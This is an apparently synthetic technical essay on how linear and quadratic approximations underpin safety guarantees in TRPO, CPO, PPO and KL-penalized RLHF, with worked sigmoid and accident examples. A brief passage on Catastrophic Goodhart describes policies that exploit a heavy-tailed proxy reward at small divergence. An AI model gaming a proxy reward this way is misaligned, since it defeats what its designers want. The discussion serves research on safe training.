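# First-order approximations in AI alignment methods and the safety guarantees that depend on them

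## What a local approximation promises and how the promise lapses

A first-order approximation, or linearization, replaces a function near a chosen point with its value at that point plus its slope times the distance moved. It extends the tangent line of school calculus to functions of many variables. Engineers and statisticians use it widely because straight lines are easy to compute with and most smooth functions are nearly straight over short distances. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, use it to train simulated robots under a safety limit, to fine-tune language models without damaging their refusals of harmful requests, to estimate which training examples produced a behavior, and to adjust a model's behavior while it runs.

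The assurance these methods give about their results holds only near the point where the slope was computed. Occasionally it is a guarantee, meaning a proved statement and its conditions. More often it is an informal argument that the approximation should be good because the step is small, but the slope alone doesn't determine how small the step must be.

### The tangent line and its remainder

Call the function f, the starting point a and the step d. The first-order approximation is

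f(a + d) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)·d.

The remainder is the true value minus the approximate one. By Taylor's theorem, if f has a continuous second derivative, the remainder equals ½·f″(c)·d² for some point c between a and a + d. The second derivative measures curvature, or how fast the slope changes. The remainder therefore shrinks roughly with the square of the step, which is why linearization works so well for small steps. But c can lie anywhere along the path, and a calculation done only at a cannot measure the curvature farther out.

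In a model with n parameters, the slope becomes a list of n numbers, the gradient, and the curvature becomes an n-by-n matrix, the Hessian. For a model with a billion parameters, that matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. The curvature may also be close to zero in most directions and large in a few, so a step length that is harmless in one direction can be much too long in another.

The region of validity is the set of steps or inputs for which the remainder stays below a stated tolerance. Without a tolerance, "near the starting point" has no definite meaning.

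### A worked example

A policy is the probability distribution over actions, or over next tokens, that a model defines. Suppose a policy makes one decision and has one adjustable parameter, θ. It takes a dangerous action with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the S-shaped sigmoid function. Training starts at θ = −4, where this probability is 1.8%, and increases θ because higher values earn more reward. The designers allow a probability of at most 5%.

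The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.0177 at −4. The linearized constraint is therefore 0.0180 + 0.0177·d ≤ 0.05, which permits a step of 1.81. That step moves θ to −2.19, where the true probability is 10.1%, twice the limit. The true probability reaches 5% at a step of 1.06.

The line has the exact slope of the sigmoid at the starting point, so it is very accurate for small steps. Its error is 0.009 percentage points at a step of 0.1 and 0.036 points at 0.2, about four times as much for twice the distance. Over longer steps the line gives too low a probability because the sigmoid bends upward here. By θ = −2.19, the sigmoid's slope is five times what it was at the start. Adding the curvature term raises the predicted probability there from 5% to 7.8%, and adding a third-order term raises it to 9.4%, which is still below the true value.

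A real guarantee is possible here because the second derivative of the sigmoid never exceeds 0.0962. By Taylor's theorem, the true probability is then at most 0.0180 + 0.0177·d + 0.0481·d², so any upward step of 0.65 or less provably respects the limit. This guarantee slows progress, since the longest such step ends at 3.4% and leaves some of the allowance unused. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) describes the same tradeoff in training neural networks. A curvature bound that holds everywhere ensures that no update makes the objective worse, but it overestimates the curvature in most directions and makes the updates needlessly slow.

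The region of validity can also be estimated, with less computation, from derivatives at the starting point. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a LessWrong post about adjusting language models' internal activations, finds the step at which the second- and third-order terms together reach a chosen fraction of the linear term. This estimate is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the error stays within the tolerance, because it ignores everything beyond third order. For the sigmoid at −4 and a fraction of one half, the estimated step is 0.83, where the true remainder is 52% of the linear term, slightly over the tolerance.

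### KL divergence, the Fisher matrix and the trust region

Distance in θ is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. A step of 1.81 from −4 adds eight percentage points to the dangerous action, while the same step from −10 adds almost nothing. Many methods therefore measure the distance between the probability distributions themselves, usually with the KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P·log(P/Q). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. From the old policy to the new one in the example, it is

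0.018·ln(0.018/0.101) + 0.982·ln(0.982/0.899) ≈ 0.056 nats.

In the opposite order it is 0.095.

The divergence is at its minimum when the step is zero, so its slope there is zero, and a first-order approximation would predict zero divergence for every step. Methods therefore use a second-order approximation. Martens gives the KL divergence produced by a small parameter change d as ½·dᵀFd, plus terms of third order and higher. The leading term is half the squared step, weighted by the Fisher information matrix F. To compute F, one samples outputs from the model, takes the gradient of each output's log-probability, and averages the products of each pair of entries in that gradient.

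With one parameter, F is a single number, the average squared slope of the log-probability. The slope is 1 − p for the dangerous action and −p for the safe one, so F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), or 0.0177 at the start. The quadratic estimate for the step of 1.81 is ½ × 0.0177 × 1.81² = 0.029 nats, about half the true 0.056. The estimate is the same for both orders of the divergence, although their true values are 0.056 and 0.095.

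A trust region limits each update to policies within a fixed divergence of the current one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the standard algorithm of this type. TRPO expands the objective to first order and the KL divergence to second order, solves for the best step, and then shortens that step until it stays within the trust region. This last stage, called a backtracking line search, matters because the quadratic estimate can understate the divergence. With a limit of 0.03 nats, the estimate would admit the step of 1.81, but a direct calculation would reject it. Halving the step once reduces the divergence to 0.010 nats and the dangerous probability to 4.3%.

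The objective that TRPO expands is already an approximation. Changing a policy also changes how often it visits each state, and samples from the old policy do not reflect that change. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) use a surrogate objective that ignores the change and keeps the old policy's visit frequencies. The surrogate has the same value and slope as the true objective at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true objective. However, they note that this gives no guidance on how big a step to take. A line search that checks the surrogate on old samples has the same limitation.

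PPO, a widely used successor to TRPO, drops the explicit trust region. Instead, its clipped objective limits the incentive to change the importance ratio, which is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this clipping does not define a formal trust region.

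### Four ways an assurance lapses

The sigmoid example shows the simplest failure, in which a step goes beyond the region where the approximation is accurate. A more elaborate local model does not necessarily prevent this. Newton's method uses the full second-order expansion, but Martens describes how it can produce "huge and nonsensical updates" when the curvature at the starting point severely underestimates the curvature farther along. Practical second-order methods therefore add damping or a trust region.

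A guarantee can also lapse because the algorithm limits the average distance between the old and new policies, while the theorem requires control of the largest distance. Schulman and colleagues prove that updates never make the policy worse if they include a sufficient penalty on the largest KL divergence over all states. Limiting the divergence separately at every state is impractical, so their algorithm limits the average, which they call a "heuristic approximation". *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same substitution for language models, replacing the maximum over prompts in its bound with an average in the problem it solves.

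A limit on average divergence can allow a large change on a single prompt. Suppose a policy stays the same on 99 of 100 equally common prompts, but on the last one the probability of the dangerous action rises from 1.8% to 50%. The divergence on that prompt is 0.60 nats, but the average is 0.006, which is within a limit of 0.01. This example doesn't show whether training produces such uneven changes. Schulman and colleagues report that limits on the average and maximum divergence performed similarly where they compared them. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) later proved a bound that uses the average.

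A slope or Fisher matrix computed from one sample of inputs may also be wrong for other inputs the model later receives. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used 100 safe completions to estimate which directions in a language model's weights matter for safety. Suppose that on some other kind of request the policy in the example takes the dangerous action with probability σ(θ + 1), which starts at 4.7%. A step of 1.06, exactly right for the original input, raises this probability to 12.5%. The 5% limit allows a step of only 0.06 on this kind of request, and no calculation on the original input would reveal that.

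Finally, the starting point can move while the approximation stays fixed. Suppose θ rises from −4 to −1.5 in five steps of 0.5, and the designers keep using the slope from −4. They expect each step to add 0.9 percentage points and the total to reach 6.2%. The true total is 18.2%, and the last step alone adds 6.3 points. A slope recomputed just before that step would have predicted 5.2 points. Each step was modest, and the error came from reusing the old slope. Some methods for safe fine-tuning similarly identify safety-critical directions once, in the original weights, and keep later updates away from them. Springer and colleagues argue that such a fixed approximation is valid only in "a vanishingly small neighborhood" of the original weights.

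### The methods and their starting points

Alignment methods differ in what they approximate and in how often they renew the approximation. A less obvious example of a first-order approximation comes from reinforcement learning on long text. The importance ratio of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, which varies too much to use directly. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes each token's ratio as 1 + δ and shows that the usual training objective amounts to replacing the product with 1 plus the sum of the δs. This drops every product of two or more δs, and longer responses have more of these products.

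| Method | What it approximates | Around which point | Assurance | What leads out of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy updates | Reward and safety cost to first order, KL divergence to second | The current policy, renewed at each update | Reward does not fall and cost stays near its limit, up to a worst-case error | Long steps; large changes hidden in an average; too few samples |
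| KL-penalized fine-tuning | The objective is exact; the updates that pursue it use surrogates | The policy that produced the samples | The model stays close to the reference model | Old samples; errors in the gradient of the penalty |
| Projection methods for safe fine-tuning | Loss of safety as a fixed quadratic function of the weight change | The aligned model before fine-tuning | Updates that avoid the sensitive directions leave safety intact | Curvature that bends the training path; sensitive directions that rotate |
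| Influence functions | The trained model's response to a change in one example's weight | The trained model with its original data | An estimate of the effect of retraining, without retraining | Removing many examples; training that stopped short of an optimum |
| Activation steering | The model's output as a function of steering strength | The unmodified activations on a given input | Effect in proportion to strength | High strength; unfamiliar inputs |
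| Reinforcement learning on long text | The ratio for a whole response, as a sum over tokens | The policy that sampled the responses | Improving the token-level objective improves the reward for whole responses | Old samples; numerical differences between the training and sampling software; long responses |

### Where the KL penalty fits, and where the objective is at fault

KL-penalized fine-tuning differs from the other methods because its penalty is not itself a linearization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to maximize a reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the model that fine-tuning starts from. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the exact optimum, which is the reference model's probability for each output multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities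 add up to one. In the sigmoid example, if the dangerous action earns r more reward than the safe one, the optimum is exactly θ = −4 + r/β, however far that is from the reference model's θ = −4. With r = 1 and β = 0.5, the optimum is θ = −2, where the policy takes the dangerous action 11.9% of the time.

The algorithms that pursue this optimum introduce local approximations. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and the related algorithm GRPO optimize surrogates that only approximate the penalized objective. The penalty's gradient can also be inexact. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that K3, the estimate of the KL divergence that GRPO adds to its loss, has the correct average value but the wrong average gradient. In the sigmoid example, K3's average gradient matches the true one only close to the reference model. At θ = −2, the true slope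 of the penalty is 0.21 and the K3 slope is 0.10, so the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model about half as strongly as it should. An alternative called K2 has the correct average gradient for samples from the current policy, but according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), it too becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy.

The 11.9% results from the objective itself. The reward favors the dangerous action and β is too small to prevent it, so an exact optimizer would also arrive there, and better approximations would only bring the policy there more reliably.

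*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes two purposes of limiting KL divergence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the limit keeps estimates of each action's value accurate enough to use. RLHF already has accurate value estimates, and its KL penalty serves mainly to contain errors in the proxy reward, the score that training raises in place of what the designers want. The paper proves that if those errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme overestimates are not very rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the original model. These policies barely differ from the original, so the failure is not caused by too large a step. The open-source reward models examined in the paper looked mostly light-tailed, so the result is more a warning about future rewards than a diagnosis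 of those models.

One can test whether the approximation or the objective is causing harm by improving the approximation, with shorter steps or fresher samples, while keeping the objective fixed and training to the same level of reward. If the harm disappears, the approximation was probably responsible, and if it remains, the objective becomes a more likely cause.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

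A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, including untested ones, but the algorithm people run may not meet those conditions. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty their theory recommends would make the steps very small, so they replaced it and ran an algorithm the theorem does not cover. The missing guarantee is not by itself evidence of a wrong approximation or of harm. Theorems about failure are also limited. Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies exist close to the original model, but they add that whether training finds them depends on how training unfolds.

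Controlled experiments can measure the remainder directly by taking the step, evaluating the true function, and comparing the result with the approximation. Showing that the remainder causes harm is harder, because the experimenter has to change the accuracy of the approximation while holding everything else fixed. Zheng and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to train a 30-billion-parameter model that processes each token with only some of its parts, called experts. They found that fixing the choice of experts during updates helped keep training stable when samples were reused for several updates. Fixing this choice makes the first-order approximation more accurate, as they intended, but it also changes the policy being optimized, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the remainder.

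Researchers who observe released models can establish that a failure happens in the systems people use, and how often. They usually can't identify the cause, because the data, the reward and the training algorithm tend to change together between releases, and outsiders rarely have the intermediate versions they would need to recompute an approximation and check it.

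## Theorems on safe policy updates and the steps that algorithms drop

Researchers have proved bounds on how much reward a single constrained policy update can lose and how far it can push a safety cost over its limit. The proofs cover an idealized update, but the researchers ran one that takes less computation. Their theory starts from an exact formula.

### An exact identity and its approximation

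In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states, takes an action in each and collects rewards. The return J(π) of a policy π is the expected sum of those rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterward, minus the expected return from following π from s onward. In every state, the advantages of π's actions average to zero, weighted by how often π takes each action.

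Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, laid the foundation for the later theory, which uses their identity for comparing an old policy π with a new one π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

E averages the old policy's advantages over the states that π′ visits, with later visits discounted, and over the actions that π′ takes there. The identity follows from writing each advantage as the reward for the step, plus γ times the old policy's value in the next state, minus its value in the current state. In the discounted sum along a run of the new policy, the value terms cancel in pairs, except for the old policy's value in the starting state. The sum is therefore the new return minus the old one.

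The identity is exact, but using it requires knowing which states π′ visits, and that means running π′ first. The surrogate objective uses the states the old policy visits instead, while keeping the new policy's actions. Its error is a sum over states, where each term is the change in how often the agent visits the state times the new policy's average advantage there. Both factors are zero at the old policy and grow in proportion to the step size when the step is small, so the error grows with the square of the step size, and the surrogate has the same slope as the true objective at the old policy.

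Suppose an accident requires two wrong actions in a row. The old policy takes each with probability 10%, so accidents happen in 1% of runs. A new policy takes each with probability 30%. Treat an accident as a cost of 1 and ignore discounting. At the first decision, the new policy raises the chance of an error by 0.2, and the old policy would follow that error with a second one 10% of the time, so the expected cost rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. At the second decision, the new policy adds 0.2 in each run where the first error has occurred. Under the new policy that is 30% of runs, which adds 0.06 and brings the total to the true accident rate of 9%. The surrogate is computed with the old policy's 10% instead, so it adds only 0.02 and gives an estimate of 5%. With a 5% limit, an algorithm that relies on the surrogate would accept the new policy even though it causes accidents almost twice as often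 as allowed.

### Bounding what the surrogate misses

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, controls this error by mixing policies. The new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and an improved one with probability α. In Schulman and colleagues' slightly simplified form, the true return is at least the surrogate minus 2εγα²/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the improved policy's average advantage. But mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that the method still has no version for neural networks that keeps the guarantee at every step.

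The main theorem behind trust region policy optimization (TRPO) extends the bound to any pair of policies. α is no longer the mixing probability but the total variation distance between the two policies in the state where they differ most. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. The penalty becomes 4εγα²/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action.

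One of the two proofs shows why α is squared. It pairs the policies so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement and misses only the effects of later ones, so an error requires at least two disagreements. In the accident example, α is 0.2 and the chance of disagreeing twice is 4%, which equals the gap between 9% and 5%.

Since the squared total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, the same bound holds with KL. The bound gives a penalty coefficient that guarantees no update makes the policy worse. With γ = 0.99, this coefficient is 39,600ε. Small changes in action probabilities can increase the surrogate only by a limited amount, and once the largest divergence exceeds about 0.000013 nats, the penalty is greater than any possible increase, so the bound cannot certify an improvement. The TRPO experiments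 on simulated robots allowed an average divergence of 0.01 nats, nearly 800 times as much.

Achiam and colleagues extended the theory to safety costs with constrained policy optimization (CPO). The agent collects costs as well as rewards, and the expected discounted sum of costs must stay below a limit d. They bound the shift in state visits using the total variation distance between the old and new policies, averaged over the states the old policy visits, whereas TRPO's theorem uses the maximum over states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already derived a similar bound and used it to limit the worst-case loss from a TRPO step.

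Trust regions limit KL divergence, so one more inequality bounds the average total variation distance by the square root of half the average KL divergence. TRPO measures that divergence from the old policy to the new one, and CPO measures it from the new policy to the old one. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* points out that the bound holds in either direction because total variation distance is symmetric.

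The result for safety is CPO's Proposition 2. If an update satisfies the surrogate cost limit and keeps the average divergence below δ, then

true cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Proposition 1 bounds the reward an update can lose by an expression of the same form.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600. Most of their tasks assign a cost of 1 to each step in an unsafe state, so the discounted total can never exceed 200. With a limit of 10, the bound reaches that maximum when ε is about 0.034, and is uninformative for any larger ε. To guarantee a cost of at most twice the limit, ε would have to stay below 0.0018.

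The proposition removes the maximum over states from one factor but keeps it in the other, ε, which the algorithm never computes. A large change in one rarely visited state can therefore still make ε large, even if it barely affects an average.

### From the theorem to the code

Even this bound does not cover the update that CPO computes, because the algorithm departs from the theory in five places.

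| In the theory | In the working algorithm | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on divergence, in both the objective and the cost constraint | A fixed trust region with average KL divergence at most δ | "The limit holds" weakens to Proposition 2, which allows an excess |
| Surrogate reward and cost of the actual new policy | Straight lines in the parameters θ | The proposed step can break the surrogate cost limit, so Proposition 2 no longer applies to it |
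| Exact KL divergence | A quadratic built from the Fisher matrix | The proposed step can leave the trust region |
| Exact inverse of the Fisher matrix | Conjugate gradient, an iterative approximation | The direction of the step is itself approximate |
| True expected costs, advantages and divergences | Estimates from sampled runs | The algorithm cannot confirm that a step meets the conditions |

Achiam and colleagues made the first change to avoid very small steps, as in TRPO. The Fisher matrix is too large to invert, so the conjugate gradient method replaces the inverse. It repeatedly multiplies vectors by the matrix and stops after a set number of rounds. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), for example, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues ran TRPO with ten rounds and estimated the matrix from a tenth of the samples.

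With the second change, the proposed step no longer meets the conditions of Proposition 2. The surrogate is already a first-order approximation of the true cost, and the algorithm then linearizes the surrogate in θ. The errors from these two approximations are independent. The sigmoid example in the previous section had only one decision, so the surrogate was exact and the whole error came from linearizing in θ. In the accident example, the surrogate is already linear in the action probabilities, and the whole error comes from the outdated state visits.

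*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) gives a worst-case bound on how far the true cost can exceed its limit after an update that starts from a safe policy and uses a linearized constraint. The bound is again Taylor's remainder, which here is half the permitted step size times the largest second derivative of the cost anywhere along the step.

### Line search, recovery and tightened costs

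Achiam and colleagues expected these errors and added three safeguards. The first is TRPO's backtracking line search, which here shortens the step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are both within their limits, as the proof of Proposition 2 requires. The line search therefore corrects for the errors from the linear and quadratic approximations and the approximate inverse, as far as these can be detected from the samples.

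The line search does not correct errors in the surrogate. In the sigmoid example, it would reject the step to a 10.1% risk because the surrogate is exact. In the accident example, it would accept the policy with a 9% accident rate if the trust region were wide enough, because the surrogate cost is exactly 5%. Proposition 2 accounts for that kind of error, but only by allowing the very large excess calculated above.

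Sampling error also remains, since the line search checks estimates from the same batch of runs that produced the step. Achiam and colleagues describe a case in which a poor estimate led to unsafe steps. When they gave distant costs full weight in estimating advantages, the estimated cost gradient was much too large on the more complex robots, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. They reduced the weight after a search over three values. The error was in measuring the gradient, not in extrapolating too far from it.

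When a policy is already over the limit, the ordinary update can sometimes bring the cost back down. If no step inside the trust region satisfies the linearized constraint, the algorithm instead takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and uses the whole trust region to lower the cost. Suppose the policy in the sigmoid example has overshot to θ = −2.19, where the risk is 10.1% against a limit of 5%. With δ = 0.01, the recovery step moves θ back by 0.47 and lowers the risk to 6.5%. The ordinary update can then reach the limit, so it takes over. Proposition 2 does not apply to the recovery step, because the proposition assumes that the update satisfies the surrogate limit.

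Finally, the authors tightened the constraint by applying the original limit to a larger cost. They trained a small network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task, and added a multiple of this probability to the cost. This addition also gives the algorithm a smoother signal, since the cost rises before the agent reaches the unsafe area.

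### How CPO performed in its original experiments

The original tests used two kinds of task. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe strip. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged robot called an ant and a simple humanoid, each with a policy network of two small hidden layers. The tests also included TRPO without any constraint, to confirm that the most rewarding behavior broke the limits.

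CPO brought the cost close to its limit in every task and tracked the limit almost exactly in the two point-mass tasks. The comparison method, primal-dual optimization, gradually adjusts the penalty coefficient for violations. It usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. On the ant's Circle task, the cost rose sharply near iteration 350, when the agent learned to run and the coefficient could not rise fast enough. A fixed coefficient did worse still. On the same task, a coefficient of 1 produced agents with very high costs, and a coefficient of 5 produced agents that earned no reward.

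Most of these results are for the tightened cost, because that is what CPO constrained. A separate comparison measured the true cost with and without the tightening. CPO slightly exceeded the limit without the tightening, which removed almost all of the excess when applied. The approximation error was therefore measurable here, but small enough for a modest margin to offset.

### Clipping in PPO

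Proximal policy optimization (PPO) drops the Fisher matrix and the line search. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to get TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps, with several passes over each batch of samples. For each sampled action, the surrogate multiplies the importance ratio by the advantage. PPO computes this product twice, once with the actual ratio and once with the ratio restricted to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, and keeps the smaller result.

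For an action with a positive advantage, the objective rises as the action becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches 1.2, and is flat beyond that. If the ratio has fallen to 0.7, the objective uses the unclipped ratio, and its gradient pushes the ratio back up. For an action with a negative advantage, the objective is flat when the ratio is below 0.8. The clipped objective never exceeds the surrogate, and the two have the same value and slope at the old policy.

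Some restraint on the updates clearly mattered in a test on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result is 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. The surrogate with neither averaged −0.39, because it did far worse than a random policy on one task.

However, clipping does not guarantee that the ratios stay within the range. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each round, so nothing is clipped, and Engstrom and colleagues note that the first gradient step is identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. If the step moves a ratio well past 1.2, the objective is flat there and has no gradient to bring the ratio back.

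The ratio can also keep moving because all samples share the same parameters. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that a ratio already outside the range moves farther out after a small enough step if the gradient from the whole batch points that way. Among a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task.

Even a ratio that stays in range barely limits how the probabilities of other actions in the same state can change. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an update changes them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the batch contains only the first action, its ratio is 1, yet the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove this in general for three or more actions. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) argues that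 bounded ratios do limit the total variation distance, the quantity in TRPO's theorem, but this helps only if the ratios really are bounded.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe clipping as a single-sample estimate of the total variation distance, which is inaccurate when there are many possible actions, as with a language model's tokens. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 changes it by 19 percentage points but gives a ratio of 0.81, which a range of 0.8 to 1.2 leaves unclipped. Raising another token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1% changes it by less than a tenth of a point but gives a ratio of 100, far outside that range. Rewards for generated text are also usually undiscounted (γ = 1), which makes the factor 1/(1 − γ) infinite and CPO's bound meaningless, so Qi and colleagues derive replacement bounds that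 depend on response length.

### What the audits of PPO measured

Wang and colleagues found that on three of their simulated robot tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the clipping range at the end of an update. On every task, the largest ratio exceeded 4, although the nominal ceiling was 1.2. The largest KL divergence in any sampled state grew during training.

Engstrom and colleagues saw the same excessive ratios on a simulated humanoid, but the average KL divergence stayed low, both for PPO and for a version without its usual implementation tricks. It was also low on state-action pairs that the update had not used. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the largest divergence and the second concerns the average. Well-tuned PPO behaved much like TRPO, which also limits only the average divergence and let individual ratios grow large.

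The two groups disagree about whether clipping is responsible. When Wang and colleagues removed it, ratios and divergences grew much larger and training failed on every task. Engstrom and colleagues lost little performance without it. Their unclipped version scored 831 on the humanoid, compared with 806 for standard PPO, and 2,867 on a walking robot, compared with 3,292. Each score is an average over at least 80 agents.

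The learning rate probably explains much of the difference, since a small one can keep the steps short without clipping. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each version separately, and the learning rates they selected for the unclipped version were five to eight times smaller. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) likewise found that unclipped PPO with a small learning rate kept the average divergence low on all eight tasks tested.

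Other implementation details mattered at least as much for reward. When Engstrom and colleagues added the tricks usually used with PPO to TRPO, such as rescaled observations and a declining step size, TRPO's score on the humanoid task rose from 586 to 1,030, above PPO's. A higher score for PPO is therefore weak evidence that its trust region works better than TRPO's.

Staying close to the old policy is useful only if the surrogate is accurate near that policy. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested this in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) by plotting the surrogate and the true reward along the direction of actual updates. Early in training the two agreed fairly well. Later, with the usual batch of about 2,000 samples, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward.

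The authors then repeated the comparison with far more samples, which helps separate sampling error from error in the approximation. For TRPO, the surrogate came much closer to the true reward, so most of its mismatch came from having too few samples. For PPO, the mismatch persisted, and even an accurately estimated surrogate pointed toward lower reward. This is direct evidence that the approximation is wrong for steps as long as PPO's, although the agents kept improving overall.

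Studies that enforce the trust region more strictly give mixed results. Wang and colleagues changed PPO so that clipping depends on the KL divergence and the objective pulls the policy back when it moves too far. Final rewards rose by about 15% on the walking robot and 24% on a hopping one. But *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) finds no strong link between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy. It reports that PPO with a single pass over each batch, and even the plain policy gradient, stay within the ratio bound.

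### Loose bounds and good results

These bounds cover the worst case, and a typical update may not come near it. They must hold in every environment, including one where each changed action sends the agent to the worst possible state and keeps it there. If actions have no influence on later states, the old and new policies visit the same states and the surrogate is exact. Even then, with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Proposition 2 allows an excess of 1,400ε. Most tasks lie between these extremes. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO tends to improve steadily despite its departures from the theory, and CPO stayed close to its limits in the original tests, although its bound allowed much larger violations.

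Average and maximum limits on divergence performed similarly in only one task, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy. Limiting the maximum was impractical in the other tasks, and in this one it made learning somewhat slower. A policy with so few parameters has little ability to change its behavior in one state without changing it in others, so the result is weak evidence about large networks.

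Good results also don't support a bound this loose, because a much worse algorithm would satisfy it too. The practical evidence that CPO is safe comes from its measured constraint costs in particular tasks. It kept to its limits less reliably on Safety Gym, a later and more varied set of simulated robot tasks.

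## What a KL penalty does and does not bound

A trust region limits how far one update can move a policy, but many small updates can add up to a large change. The KL penalty in RLHF discourages the policy from drifting far from the reference model over the whole of training, because the proxy reward tends to be most accurate on responses similar to those the reference model produces.

### The objective and its exact solution

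In symbols, the KL-penalized objective is

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a complete response drawn from π, r(y) is its proxy reward and π_ref is the reference model. The exact solution described earlier is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the rescaling constant. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. Maximizing the objective therefore amounts to bringing the network as close as possible to π*, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* shows.

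The coefficient β determines how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference model. The reference model has zero penalty, so at the optimum the penalty cannot exceed the gain in proxy reward over the reference model. The KL divergence is therefore at most that gain divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, that is at most 20 nats.

A limit on KL divergence restricts how much more likely any event can become. If an event has probability q under the reference model and p under the new policy, the divergence is at least p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). An impossible event therefore stays impossible, but a rare event can become common. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 1.2%, and under a limit of 10 nats it can rise to 76%.

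### The square-root law

When β is large, the exponential is close to a straight line, exp(r/β) ≈ 1 + r/β. Each response's probability then changes by a fraction (r − μ)/β, where μ is the mean reward under the reference model. If σ² is the variance of the reward there, the mean reward rises by about σ²/β and the divergence is about σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain ≈ σ·√(2·KL).

Under the square-root law, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a reward gain of 0.2 standard deviations, and 2 nats allows a gain of 2. The law is a local approximation, and its leading error term depends on how skewed the rewards are. In the earlier sigmoid example, where the dangerous action earns 1 more than the safe one and β is 0.5, the optimal policy raises the probability of the dangerous action by 10.1 percentage points at a divergence of 0.130 nats. The square-root law gives 6.8 points.

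For Gaussian rewards, the law is exact at every β, and no other policy with the same KL divergence can do better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof. By a standard inequality, t times the gain is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the reference model's average of exp(t(r − μ)), for any positive t. For Gaussian rewards, that logarithm is t²σ²/2, so dividing by t bounds the gain by KL/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·KL).

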